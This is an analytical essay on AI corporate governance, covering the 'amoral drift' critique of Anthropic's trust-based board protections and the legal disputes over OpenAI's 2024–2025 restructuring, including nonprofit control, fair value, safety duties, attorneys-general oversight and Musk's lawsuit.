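The *Harvard Law Review* article *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that Anthropic protected its board from the wrong people. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use it for the way public companies gradually abandon their social commitments. Directors fear that a buyer promising higher profits will take over the company, and they wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise stockholders' returns.

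According to the article, the greater pressure in AI companies comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and technology partners with a large stake in future profits. AI developers depend on them for scarce skills and enormous computing power, no matter who elects the directors.

The listing should offer good protection against a hostile takeover, since someone who bought every Class A share would still have less than half of the general votes. But it would make it easier for employees to sell their shares, which would give them a more immediate interest in the price. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, employees would also have a formal role in overruling the trust. The article assumes that their equity will outweigh their concern for the mission. That was plausible at OpenAI in 2023, but nobody has tested it at Anthropic.

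The article also doubts that trustees on one-year terms will develop much loyalty to their role. Research suggests that foundation-owned companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". Turnover at the trust supports this doubt, as four of the first five trustees have left. Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, stayed for about seven months before taking a job at the company. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee, but trustees who might later want one have a reason to stay on good terms with management, even if they own no shares.

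Financial pressure may be the hardest to resist. Colson, of the AI Policy Institute, told Time in 2024 that a shortage of capital could force Anthropic's directors to choose between compromise with a large technology company and collapse. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, so it was not close to collapse. But according to Mowshowitz, it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and a board with bills that large will find it expensive to delay a profitable model.

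## The legal questions in OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI set out to free its business from the nonprofit that controlled it. Anthropic did roughly the reverse by giving outsiders more power over its board as it grew. Feldman has made no known public statement on OpenAI, including Altman's dismissal, the restructuring and Musk's lawsuit, so the arguments below come from other people.

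### Three versions of the plan

OpenAI (2024) first proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares and hire staff to do charitable work in areas "such as health care, education, and science". It would no longer oversee AI development.

On May 5, 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced that its nonprofit would keep control. It would still remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many AGI companies.

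The final version took effect on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and holds special Class N stock, which gives it sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. OpenAI put the Foundation's share of the ordinary equity at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

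| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business? | The PBC's board, with the nonprofit as one stockholder | The nonprofit, by appointing and removing the PBC's directors | The nonprofit, by appointing directors and approving safety decisions |
| What duty do the PBC's directors owe? | To balance three interests | To balance three interests | To consider only the mission on safety and security, and otherwise to balance |
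| Who gets the profit? | Stockholders, with the future of the caps unclear | Stockholders, without caps | Stockholders, without caps; the nonprofit has 26 percent and a right to more |

### The case for ordinary equity

OpenAI's reason for all three versions was that it needed to raise more money. In 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said investors at this scale needed "conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares that rise in value with the company.

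In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. They added that OpenAI had to compete for staff with companies that could offer ordinary shares, and that if it fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI first.

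In April, critics replied in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) that OpenAI's purpose was never to win a race. Its Charter commits it to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first. The critics also pointed out that investors had complained about the complicated capital structure, but that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying it required ending the nonprofit's control.

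OpenAI's revision three weeks later supports the critics on that point, since it removed the profit caps but kept nonprofit control. The need for capital explains removing the caps well, but it doesn't explain the December plan well. Investors' conditions are also weaker evidence that the plan was necessary than they seem, because OpenAI had agreed to them.

### Whether a charity may give up control of its work

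A charity's directors have less freedom than a company's to change what their organization does. *An Open Letter* relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision that people who control a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. The foundation has no legal power to take an action that clearly threatens those goals, even if directors with no personal interest in the action approve it. The signatories argued that no sum of money could give the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had. They compared the restructuring plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

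OpenAI's founding documents support this argument. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes a 2015 certificate that made the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose. General charity work in health care and education fits poorly with that purpose, whether it is to develop AI for the public or to ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

OpenAI's lawyers responded in their May 15 letter to a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They said OpenAI was neither selling nor converting the nonprofit. They also said the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial interests in the capped-profit company, and that nobody had diverted those to private use. According to the letter, the nonprofit had transferred earlier assets to that company in 2019 but received a stake that an independent valuation found to be worth as much.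 The lawyers also cited Mozilla, a nonprofit foundation whose for-profit subsidiary makes the Firefox browser.

This is a reasonable defence of a nonprofit that owns a business, but not of the December plan, because the lawyers relied on the nonprofit keeping control. They even quoted a brief by former employees that called the existing structure a "fundamental safeguard". *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the twelve former employees behind that brief, represented by Lessig, argued that removing nonprofit control would "fundamentally violate its mission". OpenAI dropped the plan before any court decided whether it was lawful.

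The dispute then moved to how much control the nonprofit had kept. The nonprofit no longer manages the business but chooses the directors who do. In a second letter in May, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the Delaware Supreme Court in warning that even a majority of votes does not amount to active control.

The nonprofit also shares the power to dismiss those directors with the other stockholders, who can remove them by a two-thirds vote but cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote, the other stockholders have 74 percent of the votes. To remove a director without the nonprofit's support, the holders of about nine-tenths of those shares, including Microsoft, would have to agree. That would be difficult, but directors who displease investors cannot ignore the possibility.

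The overlap between the two boards may matter more. When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter was also due to sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI said this would avoid "fragmented governance", but it means that most of the people who are supposed to supervise the company also run it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but it was reversed within five days, which largely supports Weissman's conclusion.

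### Whether the nonprofit received fair value

Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2 percent of the equity and was entitled to all profits above the caps. It exchanged these for its 26 percent stake and a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. OpenAI has not published the caps in full, so outsiders cannot calculate what the nonprofit gave up.

*OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) gives a simple picture of investors with different claims on the company's future profits. Based on this picture, suppose that those claims have caps totalling $300 billion and that the company pays out its whole value at once. Investors receive the first $300 billion, and the nonprofit receives the rest. This example leaves out the nonprofit's earlier 2 percent and its warrant.

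**Hypothetical: what the nonprofit receives if investors' caps total $300 billion**

| Value of the company | Old claim: everything above the caps | New claim: 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | Nothing | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit's old claim and its new stake are worth the same when the company is worth about $405 billion, and the old claim is worth more only above that value. This comparison depends on the assumed caps. If they totalled $1 trillion, the old claim would pay nothing in any of the three cases.

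Uncertainty makes the old claim more valuable because, under the caps, the nonprofit gained most from the most extreme successes. If investors valued the company at $500 billion because it had an even chance of ending up worth $1 trillion or nothing, the old claim would pay $350 billion on average, and the 26 percent stake only $130 billion.

OpenAI can reply that the old structure made those successes less likely. In the example, 26 percent of a $1 trillion company is worth as much as the old claim on a $560 billion company. If the caps would have kept OpenAI below $560 billion, and ordinary equity let it reach $1 trillion, the nonprofit would gain from the exchange. Nobody can verify that comparison, because nobody can observe how the company would have done under the old structure.

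The warrant is meant to restore some of the lost upside. It gives the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the company starts at $500 billion and issues no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. At $5 trillion, the old claim in the example would pay $4.7 trillion and the 26 percent stake would be worth $1.3 trillion, so the warrant would have to supply $3.4 trillion to make up the difference. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but had not disclosed the amount when Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) appeared in November. The statement adds that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution.

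Control of OpenAI may also have a price. Public Citizen argued that OpenAI should pay independent charities at least $30 billion for it, citing the 1990s conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross of California, which produced more than $3.2 billion for charity. OpenAI's lawyers answered that there was nothing to pay for because the nonprofit was keeping control, and that the health cases rested on a statute that did not apply. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $97.4 Billion OpenAI Bid in Court Filings* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the bid as a sham by a competitor. The bid is poor evidence of a market price because Musk said he would withdraw it if OpenAI remained a nonprofit.

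Independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. California's attorney general accepted OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair or reasonable for the nonprofit and did not set out a valuation in the agreement.

### Whether balancing weakens the mission

The old operating agreement placed the mission above profit, while a PBC's directors normally balance the two. OpenAI argued that the mission would be safe because the PBC would adopt it and the nonprofit could replace the PBC's directors. *Not For Private Gain* replied in its May letter that replacing them would not be enough. A replacement appointed by the nonprofit would have the same duty to balance mission and profit as a director appointed by investors.

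OpenAI had also complained in December 2024 that the nonprofit's board could not "directly consider" the interests of those who financed the mission. The critics answered that it could, if doing so served the mission. In practice, the PBC form therefore lets directors favour investors when doing so does not serve the mission.

The attorneys general removed that freedom in decisions about safety and security. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC's certificate must require its directors to consider "only the Mission" in these decisions, and not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar term.

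The memorandum also strengthens the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. A contract must give the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the PBC but may attend all PBC board meetings.

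In this area OpenAI's directors have a much stricter duty than PBC law imposes, although its limits are uncertain. The duty clearly covers a decision to release a risky model, but it may not cover a decision to lobby against a safety law. The critics regretted that the attorneys general had not explicitly covered lobbying. A document from September 2024 defines some of the committee's powers, but OpenAI had not published it by November 2025. The committee's members are part-time directors, who would need their own staff to challenge a company with thousands of employees.

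Goldblatt raises a more basic objection in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*. Delaware designed the PBC for profit-making companies that want to add a public purpose, and OpenAI used it to make room for profit in an organisation that already had a public purpose. Goldblatt argues that the result creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". The rule for safety decisions partly addresses this objection, because it restores the old order of priorities where a mistake could do the most harm. Pricing, partnerships and most other business decisions remain subject to balancing.

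*Not For Private Gain* concluded in November that the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. It particularly welcomed the safety terms, and mainly regretted the loss of the profits above the caps and of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, which left the nonprofit free not to commercialise it, but they no longer do. The group also welcomed the survival of the Charter's promise to stop competing, but noted that the promise is not in the PBC's certificate and so does not legally bind the company. The California memorandum requires the PBC only to publish the Charter, as a description of the principles it will use.

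### Who can enforce the mission

The attorneys general are still mainly responsible for enforcement. They oversee the business through the nonprofit's powers over it, which have shrunk. But according to *Not For Private Gain*, oversight could increase in practice, because the attorneys general can now enforce specific promises as well as a broad fiduciary duty.

The California memorandum provides for meetings with senior managers of the PBC every quarter and with members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The PBC must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not normally require. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the proposal. A court in San Francisco will settle disputes,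 and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The weak point is that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied solely on what OpenAI had told him, according to the memorandum. Yet he told Fortune (2025) that his office had carried out a "robust investigation" lasting a year and a half. His agreement not to object is conditional on the accuracy of OpenAI's information, which gives the company a reason to be truthful but does not help anyone find out whether it was.

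The Foundation could also sue. Its stake is well above Delaware's 2 percent threshold for suing, and the attorneys general could press it to act. But nearly all its directors also sit on the board they would be suing.

Donors have had less success. Musk asked California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name and did not get it, so his federal suit, filed in August 2024, rested on his own position as a donor. It included a charitable trust claim, which alleged that OpenAI had used assets given for a charitable purpose in other ways. Musk argued that he and others had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a public interest organisation, as Verfassungsblog (2026) explained during the trial. He sought between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft*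 (2026).

Musk's claim depended on whether his donations had created a trust. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, indicated that if they had, she would be inclined to stop OpenAI's business from leaving the nonprofit's control. If they had not, Musk had no right to sue. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor quoted in Fortune (2025), said that a donor without a binding contract could not prevent a nonprofit from converting. Musk conceded at the trial that he had no contract. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), he said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and its corporate charter. The concession weakened his case but did not decide it, because a charitable trust can exist without a contract.

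*Musk vs. Altman* (Gadinis, 2026) recounts that on May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The ruling therefore did not determine whether the donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it.

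An opinion article in GeekWire criticizes the attorneys general for letting charitable assets move into an investor-owned structure "without judicial review", and predicts that other founders will follow the precedent. A court might well have approved the same terms, but it would normally have had to explain why. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, made a similar point after the verdict against Musk, in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026). He thought the underlying issue had merit, "even if Musk is not an ideal messenger", and that the attorneys general should explain to the public why they approved the restructuring.
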